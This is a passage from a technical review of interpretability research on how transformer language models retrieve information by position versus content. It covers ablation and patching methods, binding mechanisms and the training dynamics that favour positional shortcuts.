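| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.4% | 0.5% | 29.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.5% | 0.1% | 25.4% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.8% | 0.2% | 31.3% | 16.1% |

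Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappears to the softmax denominator, which changes fastest at the start of the text, and the rest to position information in the residual stream. Switching off RoPE's rotations while keeping the mask made the effect of absolute position two to three times larger. Their explanation is that unrotated queries and keys expose the residual stream's position information directly.

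The two sources are harder to separate than this suggests. A head computes its logits before its softmax, so that softmax's denominator cannot change them. As Ruscio and colleagues define their measure, the mask could affect a head's logits only through what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. The models were also not trained to run without the mask, and removing it may change their activations in other ways. Ruscio and colleagues treat the split into two additive parts as approximate.

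Their figures also conflict, because the overall share of the effect that survives removing the mask can't be lower than the lowest layer's share. In Llama, they report that between 50% and 70% survives in every layer, but the averages over all heads imply that only about 35% does. In Mistral, the layers range from about 50% to 90%, but the overall figure is 12%. The experiments support the conclusion that the causal mask contributes a good deal of absolute position, especially early in the text, but they don't establish exact proportions.

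Part of the remaining effect comes from the start token. With the mask off, replacing the start token's embedding in Llama with a random token's embedding reduced the effect on the first five queries by 40%. The start token always has index 0, so a regression on position would count some content-based attention to it as a preference for an absolute index.

Ruscio and colleagues could not trace the effect to a few components. In a smaller Llama model, removing the direction in the residual stream that best predicts a token's index reduced the effect by only 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most strongly to the attention sink reduced it by 8%, compared with 17% for 52 heads chosen at random.

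### Separating content and position by averaging or by design

Averaging over many inputs is another way to estimate the position part of a vector, and it works at any depth. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies this to models that divide an image into a grid of patches and treat each patch as a token. At each layer, the method subtracts the overall average vector from each token's vector, then averages the results across images at each grid position to get the position part. The content part is what remains of a token's vector after subtracting both averages.

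The paper applied the method to 5,000 images and two models, one trained on labelled images and the other, DINOv2, trained without labels. In both models, content-content interactions were the largest by squared size, followed by content-position interactions. Individual heads specialised in different kinds of interaction, and some mainly compared positions. Squared size does not measure how much a term affects the model's output.

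As a check, the paper reports that linear classifiers trained to find a patch's place in the grid from the content part alone did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method makes the content part average to zero at every place, which removes most of what a linear classifier could use. Position could still affect the content part in other ways. In text, averaging by index would also treat most of a group-index tag, such as "second clause", as content, because the second clause starts at a different index in different texts.

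Some language models build the separation into the architecture. In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, each key has two parts. The model computes one part from a compressed version of the token's vector and does not rotate it. It computes the other directly from the residual stream and rotates it with RoPE. The logit is then exactly the sum of an unrotated and a rotated dot product, as in Pythia.

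The compressed vector in this design can still contain position, since earlier layers may have written it into the residual stream. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, tested this on a 114-million-parameter model they had trained. They divided each passage into 16 sections and trained linear classifiers to predict which section a token came from. In layer 12, accuracy was 21.7% from the compressed vector and 37.2% from the full residual stream, compared with 6.25% by chance. A classifier that identified whether a token referred to a character was right 95.5% of the time with either vector.

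The first classifier's accuracy of 21.7% is more than three times the chance rate, so it doesn't support S and colleagues' conclusion that the compressed vector represents only content and discards position. The vector seems to carry less position information than the residual stream, but some remains, and a head could use it through the unrotated part of its keys. The rotated part comes from the whole residual stream and can vary with content. Even here, the split between unrotated and rotated coordinates only approximately separates content from position.

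## Ablation and patching when content and position disagree

Splitting a logit shows what a head's attention depends on, but not whether the model uses what the head retrieves. Ablation tests this by removing a component's contribution, running the model again and measuring how much accuracy falls. A sharp fall means the model was relying on that component for those inputs.

The drop in performance from ablating a head doesn't show how the head chooses its target. Suppose two models do well on records whose fifth token is always a city, one using a head that recognises cities and the other using a head that reads the fifth position. Both heads copy the same city to the same place, so ablating either one removes the same information and causes the same drop. This is why the study of Pythia's bracket-matching head needed a key swap as well as an ablation.

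Ablation is more informative when the city moves from its usual position. If a model has both heads and we test it on records with the city in third place, removing the city-recognising head should still hurt performance, but removing the slot-five head should not. It may even help, because that head now copies the wrong token.

### What to put in place of the missing output

The simplest method, zero ablation, sets a head's output to zero. But later layers were trained on the head's usual output, which may be far from zero. Suppose one entry of the output is 5.2 when the city is Paris and 4.8 when it is Rome, and a later layer subtracts 5 and uses the sign of the result. Under zero ablation the result is −5, a value that did not occur in training and may disturb computations unrelated to the city. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, here 5, so the result is 0 and only the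 information about which city it was is removed.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation.

Mean ablation preserves any information shared by all the inputs being averaged. One name occurs twice in every sentence of this type, so an average over such sentences would still contain information about the repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar in which all three names were different.

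Position information is easy to miss for the same reason. Suppose an early head writes "the city is in slot five" into the residual stream, and a later head needs this tag to find the city. If the average comes from ordinary records, which all share the same tag, the tag survives the ablation. The early head then looks unimportant, although the model depends on it. To remove the tag, the researcher has to average over records with the city in different slots.

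### Heads that take over after an ablation

In the last step of GPT-2 Small's method, three "name mover" heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues subtracted the model's output score for the repeated name from its score for the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 and was positive in 99.3% of sentences.

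When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the gap shrank by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They labelled eight of these as backup heads. Four resembled the name movers, two attended equally to both names, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. They suspect that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

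A small drop in performance after ablating a head therefore doesn't show that the model normally makes no use of it, because another head may take over. The replacement may also follow a different rule. If a head that reads by position replaces one that recognises cities, the ablated model will fail when the city moves, even though the intact model would not.

### Ablating by index when inputs differ in length

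Ablating a head at one absolute index works only if the word at that index plays the same role in every input. The third word is a verb in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" but part of the subject in "The Black Plague lasted from 1346 to 13". Ablating a head there would disrupt different steps in the two sentences, and averaging its output there would mix outputs for verbs with outputs for nouns. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging only over sentences built from the same template.

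Ignoring position also causes errors in automatic searches for a model's important connections. These searches often score each connection by adding up its effects over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that a connection with an effect of +5 at one position and −5 at another then scores zero. A connection with an effect of 1 at each of ten positions scores 10, and outranks one with an effect of 5 at the only position that matters.

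They measured both errors in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. Allowing effects to cancel changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when only the samples changed. Adding up effects instead of taking the largest one changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% when only the samples changed.

To handle inputs of different lengths, the search uses a schema, a list of labelled spans that every input contains. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" both get the label "subject". The search then scores each connection by span instead of by token position. In GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, circuits found this way reproduced the models' answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position.

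The spans must come in the same order in every input, but the usual way to separate content from position is to change the order. If one label is "target clause", inputs that put the target first can't share a schema with inputs that put it last. Labels such as "first clause" avoid this, but they align the inputs by clause position, so a head that follows the target's content would look spread out over several spans.

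### One patch, three predictions

An interchange intervention, or patch, replaces an activation instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and lets the later layers recompute. With well-chosen inputs, the new answer shows what information the activation carried.

The output-only tests could not show whether a model matches the name directly or uses it to work out a clause number. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used patches to separate these two mechanisms. They also added a third, and built pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer.

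The four clauses of the original prompt pair Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order. The question is what Tim loves, so the answer is "tea". The second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea. Its question is what Ann loves, so the answer is "pie". The patch replaces the original run's residual stream vector at the last token with the second run's. It is applied at the last layer before the model fetches the answer, where the vector specifies what to look for but does not yet contain the food.

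| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | What the model finds in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The clause that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The token "pie" | pie |
| None of these, so the patch has no effect | Nothing new | tea |

The reflexive mechanism makes sense for questions such as "Who loves tea?", although it seems to need the answer in order to find it. When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", the causal mask hides "tea", so the vector at "Tim" can't record what Tim loves. But the vector at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". The "tea" in the question picks up this pointer from the earlier "tea", and the last token uses it to find "Tim".

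Results from blocking attention between particular tokens fit this account. For questions whose answer comes first in its clause, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the question word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the question word was blocked at every layer from attending to any name or object in the list. A lexical signal doesn't require attention to those tokens, because it comes from the question word itself.

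### What the patches found

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks. The models had to answer questions such as which box an object was in or what music someone played on the guitar. The main experiments used lists of 20 clauses.

As in the U-shaped curve described earlier, position dominated at the two ends of the list, while in the middle the models gave the positional answer after only about 20% of patches. The 20% figure understates the influence of position, because many of the answers that matched none of the three predictions came from clauses close to the positional one.

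In the middle of the list, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence, and their balance depended on the order of words within a clause. The reflexive mechanism contributed most when the answer came first in its clause, as expected from the causal mask, and the lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer came last. When the answer was in the middle of a clause, the model used both.

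The positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle of lists as they grew from 3 to 20 clauses. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter ones to the length of a 20-clause list. The trend hardly changed, so the number of clauses mattered more than the number of tokens.

### Combining the three mechanisms

To check whether these mechanisms could account for the models' behaviour, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the results. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals specify. The score of the candidate answer in clause $i$ is

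$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of one clause. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring clauses. Its width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$, and the fitted curve is widest for clauses in the middle. The lexical and reflexive weights can also vary with the clause. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

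They compared these probabilities with the model's own, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table gives the results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the music task.

| Terms in the formula | Answer first in its clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position picks one exact clause | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
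| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chance for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, while exact position alone averages 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for a uniform guess. Gur-Arieh and colleagues present this as a comparison with the prevailing view that models retrieve such facts by position, but the exact version puts that view at a disadvantage by giving one clause a probability of 1. If the model chooses that clause 20% of the time, this prediction scores 0.39, however the other 80% is distributed. Spreading the positional prediction over neighbouring clauses raises the average from 0.44 to about 0.76 without any lexical or reflexive signal. More than half of the improvement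 therefore comes from describing position better, and the rest from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

The formula also simplifies how the signals interact. A lexical signal had more effect when the clause it specified was near the positional signal's clause, and less when it was near the reflexive signal's clause.

In an ordinary prompt, all three signals specify the same clause. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the answer that both signals specified. The 20% figure therefore measures how often the model follows the positional signal when the signals conflict in the middle of the list, not how much position contributes when they agree.

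### Was the reflexive pointer just the answer?

In the second prompt, the reflexive pointer specifies the token "pie", which is also the correct answer. If the model had already fetched "pie" when the researchers copied the vector, the patch would have carried the answer itself, and no pointer would be needed.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by replacing "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which does not occur in the original. A copied answer would make the model output "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would have no target. The model did not answer "cod" and generally used the positional signal instead, often choosing a clause near the one that signal specified.

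To test whether the model was instead suppressing any answer missing from its prompt, they repeated the patch one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer. This time it output "cod", so it was not suppressing the word. In a further check, they left the answer in the original prompt but blocked the last token's attention to it. The reflexive effect disappeared at the earlier layer but survived at the later one. Together these results are good evidence that the earlier vector holds a pointer.

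### Adding filler between the clauses

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted up to 500 tokens of filler, such as "this is a known fact", in each gap between clauses, with about 10,000 tokens in the longest prompts. They report this experiment for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the task with boxes.

The balance between the mechanisms barely changed until filler had made the prompt about ten times its original length. Beyond that length, the lexical effect weakened and the positional effect grew slightly. The positional signal also became less precise, with wrong answers spread over a wider range of clauses. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except at the first clause, but remained stronger in the second half.

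They suggest this combination might explain why models lose information in the middle of long inputs. As the lexical signal fades, the model depends more on a positional signal that can no longer pick out one clause. The explanation fits the data, but an experiment on one small model can't establish it for other models or ordinary documents.

### Position and token signals in GPT-2 Small

The prevailing view came from several earlier patching studies. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the name movers attend to "Mary" because other heads steer them away from "John". Four of these heads, called S-inhibition heads, attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues asked whether this change steers the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where "John" first appeared.

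Patching in the S-inhibition heads' output from other sentences can make the token and position signals disagree. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still John, but it first appears where "Mary" stands in the original. This reverses the position signal and leaves the token signal unchanged. Replacing both names with random ones, in the same places, keeps the position signal and removes the token signal. The table gives the average score gap in favour of the right name.

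| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When the two signals disagreed, the model's preference followed the position signal. Reversing only the position signal made the model prefer the wrong name, while reversing only the token signal halved the gap between the correct and wrong names. That gap is roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the token signal, where each signal is 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and the token signal is 0 for random names.

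The position signal came from heads that match content. Some attend from the second "John" to the first, and others are induction heads that attend to the token just after the first "John". Patching these heads with a changed position signal produced at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them with different names in the same places produced less than 8% of that effect. So the model detects the repetition by content and then passes on where the name first occurred.

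Adding a longer prefix to the sentences that supplied the patch left the gap almost unchanged, at 3.57 compared with 3.56, which is evidence against the signal encoding an absolute index. Wang and colleagues expect that it mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. But the prefix changes neither that distance nor the name's order among the names in the sentence, so the signal could equally encode "the second name in the sentence".

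The circuit does not fully explain how the model does the task. On its own, it produced 87% of the full model's score gap. But a targeted search found groups of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model with very different gaps, so the model must use something that the circuit lacks.

### Binding identifiers

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied larger models on prompts with two similar facts, such as Alice living in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds matching labels, called binding IDs, to the vectors at "Alice" and "France", and a different matching pair to those at "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, the model would then select the country whose label matches Bob's.

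They estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the labels on the countries. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second, because the model now gave each person the other's country. Swapping the labels on both the people and the countries restored accuracy to at least 0.97. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

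Feng and Steinhardt also moved the vectors without changing them, by altering their RoPE rotations so that the two countries, or the two people, swapped positions. The answers barely changed, which they called position independence. Binding IDs are position-independent in the sense that they don't depend on where a token sits, but the model still assigns them in order, one to the first pair and another to the second, so a binding ID could be a group index.

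If so, this is another case of position stored as content. The labels move with the vectors, but if someone rewrites the prompt to put Bob first, the model may give Bob the label that Alice had.

Labels transferred between tasks. With three pairs, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71 accuracy on the countries task, compared with 0.88 for that task's own labels and about 0.3 for random ones. Labels that were too similar confused the model, and with two pairs accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is chance. If neighbouring clauses in a long list have similar labels, the same confusion could produce the blurred positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found. On one question-answering task, Feng and Steinhardt found a mechanism they call direct binding instead of binding IDs.

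### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced such labels through the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what a character believes a container holds. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID that marks it as first or second.

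They call the retrieval step a lookback. The model stores one copy of an ID, the address, next to the information it may need later, and brings another copy, the pointer, to the place where it will answer. When a head's query contains the pointer, it matches the key that contains the address, and the head copies the information stored there.

A conflict input can again distinguish a pointer to the answer from the answer itself. Suppose Bob pours beer first, Carla pours coffee second, and the right answer is "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and the right answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the second story into the original run, one layer at a time. After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector already contained the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers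 the vector meant "the first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the original story.

The question in both stories is about Carla, so a vector that carried only her name would have left the answer at "coffee". The answer "beer" is evidence for a group index rather than a name match. Prakash and colleagues also report results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

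### Where the accounts agree and differ

All four studies found that a model can use the words of a prompt to compute a place and then retrieve information by that place. In GPT-2 Small the place survives a longer prefix, and in LLaMA it survives a change in the tokens' rotations, so it is not simply an absolute index. The Ann and Tim example alone can't rule out an absolute index, because the second clause starts at the same index in both prompts.

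Prakash and colleagues could explain retrieval in their results with ordering IDs alone, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed two further mechanisms. The length of the lists probably explains much of the difference. In a story with two characters, each one is either first or last, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that position dominates in those places. Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs, which leaves at most one in the middle.

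The earlier studies of binding IDs and lookbacks also tested retrieval of only the last item in each clause or sentence, so they were unlikely to find the reflexive mechanism, which matters most when the answer comes first. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, but conclusions from two-item lists don't carry over to the middle of a long list.

### What failure after shuffling shows

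Reordering an input can also mislead when the model fails. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before answering. They rearranged finished chains for mathematics problems and made four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters answer immediately.

Shuffling the sentences in the chains changed accuracy by at most 0.045, so the models could find what they needed without the original sentence order. This counts against a reader that depends on the answer being in a fixed place. Shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy to about the level of an empty chain, although the correct answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of those shuffled chains.

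He et al. prove that a model's reaction to token shuffling doesn't establish that the shuffling destroyed the information. They construct two Transformers that write identical chains but react to shuffling in opposite ways. The task is to combine a list of $n$ rotations, with 60 possible results. Each chain gives the $n$ running results and then repeats the final one $2n + 1$ times, so more than two thirds of its tokens are the answer, even after shuffling.

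One Transformer outputs the most common token in the chain. The other does so only if the chain is in its proper order, and otherwise outputs a fixed symbol. Hand-coded versions of the part of each model that reads the chain both had an accuracy of 1.000 on intact chains. After shuffling, the first still scored 1.000, while the second scored between 0.015 and 0.018, about the same as guessing. The shuffled chains contained the same information for both, so the scores differed only because the second reader requires the proper order.

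He and colleagues explain the results on mathematics problems by arguing that recovering an answer from shuffled tokens would require reordering them, which takes more sequential steps than a single pass through the model allows. That may be true, but by their own proof the drop in accuracy can't establish it. The presence of the answer doesn't settle the question either, because a short number can appear in a shuffled chain with nothing to mark it as the answer.

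A separate classifier can show whether the information is still there after shuffling. He and colleagues trained small Transformers on chains with the repeated answer, then trained a simple classifier using only token counts. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of four-layer models to between 0.696 and 0.926, depending on problem length, while the classifier scored 1.000 throughout.

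## Why training can favour position over content

Moving, swapping and patching tokens can show that a model reads by position, but not why it learned to. One explanation has three premises. First, if the target's place is constant or predictable in the training data, finding it by content and finding it by position work equally well, so the loss is the same for both. Second, the position rule can be easier to learn, so the model learns it first. Third, nothing later in training penalises that rule. Each premise holds in some experiments and fails in others.

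### When both rules fit the training data

The target's position can be predictable even when it varies. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences in which a trigger word occurs twice. At the second occurrence, the model must predict the word that followed the first. In training, the same number of irrelevant tokens, $\ell$, comes before each occurrence. With $\ell$ = 2 and trigger T, a sequence might be "p q T x r s T", and the answer is "x".

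An induction head finds "x" by matching the two triggers. A position rule can find it from the sequence length, because the last token is at index $2\ell + 3$ and the target is always in the middle, at index $\ell + 2$. Both rules get every training sequence right. They disagree on "p T x q r s T", where the answer is "x" but the middle token is "q".

Suppose a head adds a content term $c$ to the logit of any city and a position term $p$ to the logit of the fifth token. If every record has five tokens and the fifth is always the city, the target's logit is $c + p$ and the other logits are zero. The loss depends only on this sum, so an increase in $c$ lowers it exactly as much as an equal increase in $p$.

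The head may therefore learn some of each rule, and the premise does not assume that it learns only one. If training ends with $c$ = 2 and $p$ = 4, the city gets 0.99 of the attention in a training record, not counting the query's own token. If the city then moves to slot three, it gets 0.11 and slot five gets 0.84, because the position term outweighs the content term.

In ordinary data, the target's position is rarely fully predictable. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) reports that in SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions (32%) have answers in the first sentence. A rule that always looks there would fail on the other 68%. In the paper's experiments, three models were trained on only the first-sentence questions, and their scores on SQuAD's ordinary development set dropped sharply. Relative position encodings reduced the problem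 in one model, XLNet, but did not remove it.

### How much data each rule needs

If two rules fit equally well, a model may learn the one that needs fewer examples. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, compared the two in an attention layer simple enough to analyse with equations. Each input has two tokens, and each token is a random vector with $d$ entries. The correct output mixes the two vectors using the weights

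$$(1-\omega)\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x\,Q_\star Q_\star^\top x^\top\right) + \omega A$$

The rows of $x$ are the two token vectors. The first part of the formula depends on content, because it compares how far each token points along a hidden direction $Q_\star$. The second part depends only on position, because $A$ is a fixed table of weights. The number $\omega$ sets the balance, from 0 for a pure content task to 1 for a pure position task.

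In the main example, $\omega$ is 0.3, and $A$ gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. If the content part gave the first token a weight of 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on the other, its correct weights would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 on itself and 0.19 on the other.

The trained layer adds a position vector to each token, then computes attention in the same way as the content part. It learns a single direction $Q$. Cui and colleagues found two main solutions. In the positional solution, $Q$ lines up partly with the position vectors and not at all with the hidden direction. In the content solution, which they call semantic, $Q$ lines up with the hidden direction and not with the position vectors.

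The positional solution has the lower training loss when $\alpha$, the number of training examples divided by $d$, is below a threshold $\alpha_c$. Above that threshold, the content solution has the lower loss. Cui and colleagues call this a phase transition because, as $d$ and the number of examples grow together, the best solution switches abruptly at the threshold. The threshold generally rises with $\omega$, since a weaker content signal takes more examples to detect. Simulations with $d$ = 1,000 agreed well with the equations.

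The threshold probably exists because the attention layer has to estimate all $d$ entries of the hidden direction from examples, whereas the position vectors are the same in every input. Below the threshold, where the layer had learned to use position, its test error in the main example was higher than that of a plain linear layer that can use only position. The attention layer had lower error only with enough data, and never before $\alpha_c$ in any setting that Cui and colleagues tried.

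The correct output in this model combines content and position, so neither rule fits it perfectly. The threshold shows which rule is the better approximation with a given amount of data. The analysis assumes that queries and keys share one matrix, reduced to a single direction, and that the layer has one head and no trained value matrix. There are only two tokens, and they are independent random vectors, unlike words in a sentence.

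The most important limitation is that training may not reach the solution with the lower training loss. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, and Cui and colleagues started it close to the solution they wanted to study. To reach the content solution, they started at the hidden direction itself, which would not be available when training a real model. From random starting points, training could reach either solution or get stuck in a third.

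### What training reaches from a random start

*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) follows training from random starting points on almost the same task. Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a new example, so a shortage of data cannot explain a positional result.

At $\omega$ = 0.67, the content solution has the lowest loss, but the steepest way down from a random start leads towards the positional solution. The theory predicts that SGD reaches the content solution when $\omega$ is below about 0.64 and the positional solution when it is above. In simulations with 64 runs per setting, the change occurred at about the same value. It was gradual at $d$ = 1,000, where some runs above that value still reached the content solution, and became sharper as $d$ increased.

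SGD can therefore converge to a position-based solution even when a content-based one would give a lower loss and examples are unlimited. But in these simulations, this happened only when position made up almost two thirds of the task. When content had a larger share, SGD usually converged to the content-based solution.

Arnaboldi and colleagues also show how position vectors can make the start of training easier. They prove that adding these vectors never raises, and sometimes lowers, a number that determines how many training examples SGD needs before it makes real progress. In one case, the number falls from 4 to 2, and the examples needed then grow in proportion to $d\log^2 d$ instead of $d^3$. For $d$ = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that is about 48,000 examples instead of a billion. The faster start can lead to a suboptimal positional solution. In other cases, position vectors gave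 no such speed-up.

### Sharing what is learned across lengths and words

Kawata and colleagues found that neither rule is always easier to learn in the trigger task. They analysed a one-layer model after one large gradient step on its value matrix and one on the matrix that compares queries and keys. The second step strengthens both rules by adding a position term that links the last index to the target's index and a content term that links the trigger to its earlier occurrence.

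With one length and one possible trigger word, the two terms are equally strong. If the lengths vary, each length needs its own position term, because the link between indices 7 and 4 doesn't help when the last token is at index 9. All the lengths contribute to the same content term. If many words can serve as the trigger, each word needs its own content term, but the same position term works for all of them.

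Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of lengths with what they call the max-sum ratio. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with $\ell$ irrelevant tokens before each trigger, then

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

The ratio's numerator is proportional to the strongest position term, and its denominator to the combined content signal. The division by $\ell$ arises because attention starts out uniform, so each token has a smaller effect on the gradient in a longer sequence. The table gives the ratio when every length in the range is equally common.

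| Values of $\ell$ in training | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 only | 1.00 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
| 10 to 19 | 0.14 |
| 10 to 109 | 0.04 |

Kawata and colleagues prove that the model finds the right word regardless of where the triggers are when the ratio is below one threshold, and fails on some rearranged sequences when the ratio is above another. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible trigger words, so ten times as many trigger words require a ratio about ten times lower.

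The proof depends on a simplified model. Each token's vector already includes the identity of the token before it, which an ordinary Transformer would need an earlier head to supply. Each index also has its own position vector, so the model cannot easily transfer a rule from one length to another. RoPE represents a given relative offset the same way at every length, so varying the length alone would not weaken a rule based on that offset. Kawata and colleagues report a similar switch from position to content under standard training.

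### Number chains and letter chains

Urrutia and colleagues' (2026) training runs on number and letter chains are evidence against the idea that Transformers learn position by default. The 12-layer models used RoPE and were trained on 432,000 sequences of 17 tokens. Chains of one to four steps (hops) were equally common, and the answers were spread evenly over the first eight positions.

A two-hop number chain, shortened here, is "a b c d 3 1". The final "1" leads back one token to "3", which leads back three tokens to "b". In the trained model, an early layer copied "b" to the position of "3", and a later layer copied it from there to the last token, so the model did not follow the chain from the end. A letter chain such as "a4 b3 c2 ga fg" has the same structure, but "fg" leads to the pair that starts with "g", which is "ga", and "ga" leads to "a4" in the same way.

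On the number task, the model first learned to solve one-hop chains, then chains of two, three and four hops. Its positional heads also appeared in steps, and each extra hop needed another head to do another count. Symbolic heads that preserved the answer appeared early enough not to delay the learning.

In the letter task, which needs only symbolic heads, the model learned all four chain lengths at almost the same time. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this to the head in the last layer, which was needed for every chain length and was the last to become symbolic. Both tasks have the same number of hops, so hop count alone does not explain the difference between them.

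A Transformer with RoPE can therefore learn content-based heads without a long positional stage first. But these tasks do not show which rule a model learns when a content-based rule and a positional one both work. The number task requires counting, and the letter task cannot be solved by reading from a fixed position because its answers are spread evenly across positions.

Preserving an answer already found was the only step for which the models could have used either content or position. They used symbolic heads for it, but this is weak evidence of a general preference for content, because the scores are not very informative about a head that attends mainly to the last token itself.

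### Whether later training removes a position rule

A model can also learn a position rule that is wrong in many training examples. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studies a 12-layer RoPE model trained on 17-line programs. The first 16 lines each set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the last names a variable whose value the model must give. If the program includes "b=8", "q=b" and "z=q", the value of z is 8. Other lines form chains that don't lead to the answer.

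| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model mostly does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Guesses a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Rises to 56% | Returns the number from line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises from 56% to over 99.9% | Follows the chain of variables |

In the middle stage, the model gave the right answer to more than 90% of the programs whose answer was on line 1. Every line has four tokens, so the number on line 1 is always the program's third token. The shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top.

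These results support the premise that position can be easier to learn, but contradict the claim that nothing later penalises relying on it. The model kept making errors on programs with the answer on another line, and it eventually learned to follow the variables. The pressure from such exceptions depends on how common they are. For example, if a shortcut fails in 1% of examples and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 in those cases, the failures add only about 0.07 to the average loss.

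The model still had the first-line shortcut at the end of training. Wu and colleagues took programs whose answer was on line 1 and replaced the last token's vector, just after the first layer, with the vector from a program with a different starting number. The model's answer changed to the new number more than 80% of the time. The number had reached the last token too early for the model to have followed the chain. They conclude that the later mechanism builds on the shortcut and overrides it when necessary.

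The shortcut may persist partly because it gives the right answer in these programs, so training on them doesn't penalize it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the second-line shortcut also gives the right answer when the answer is on line 2, yet that shortcut disappeared.

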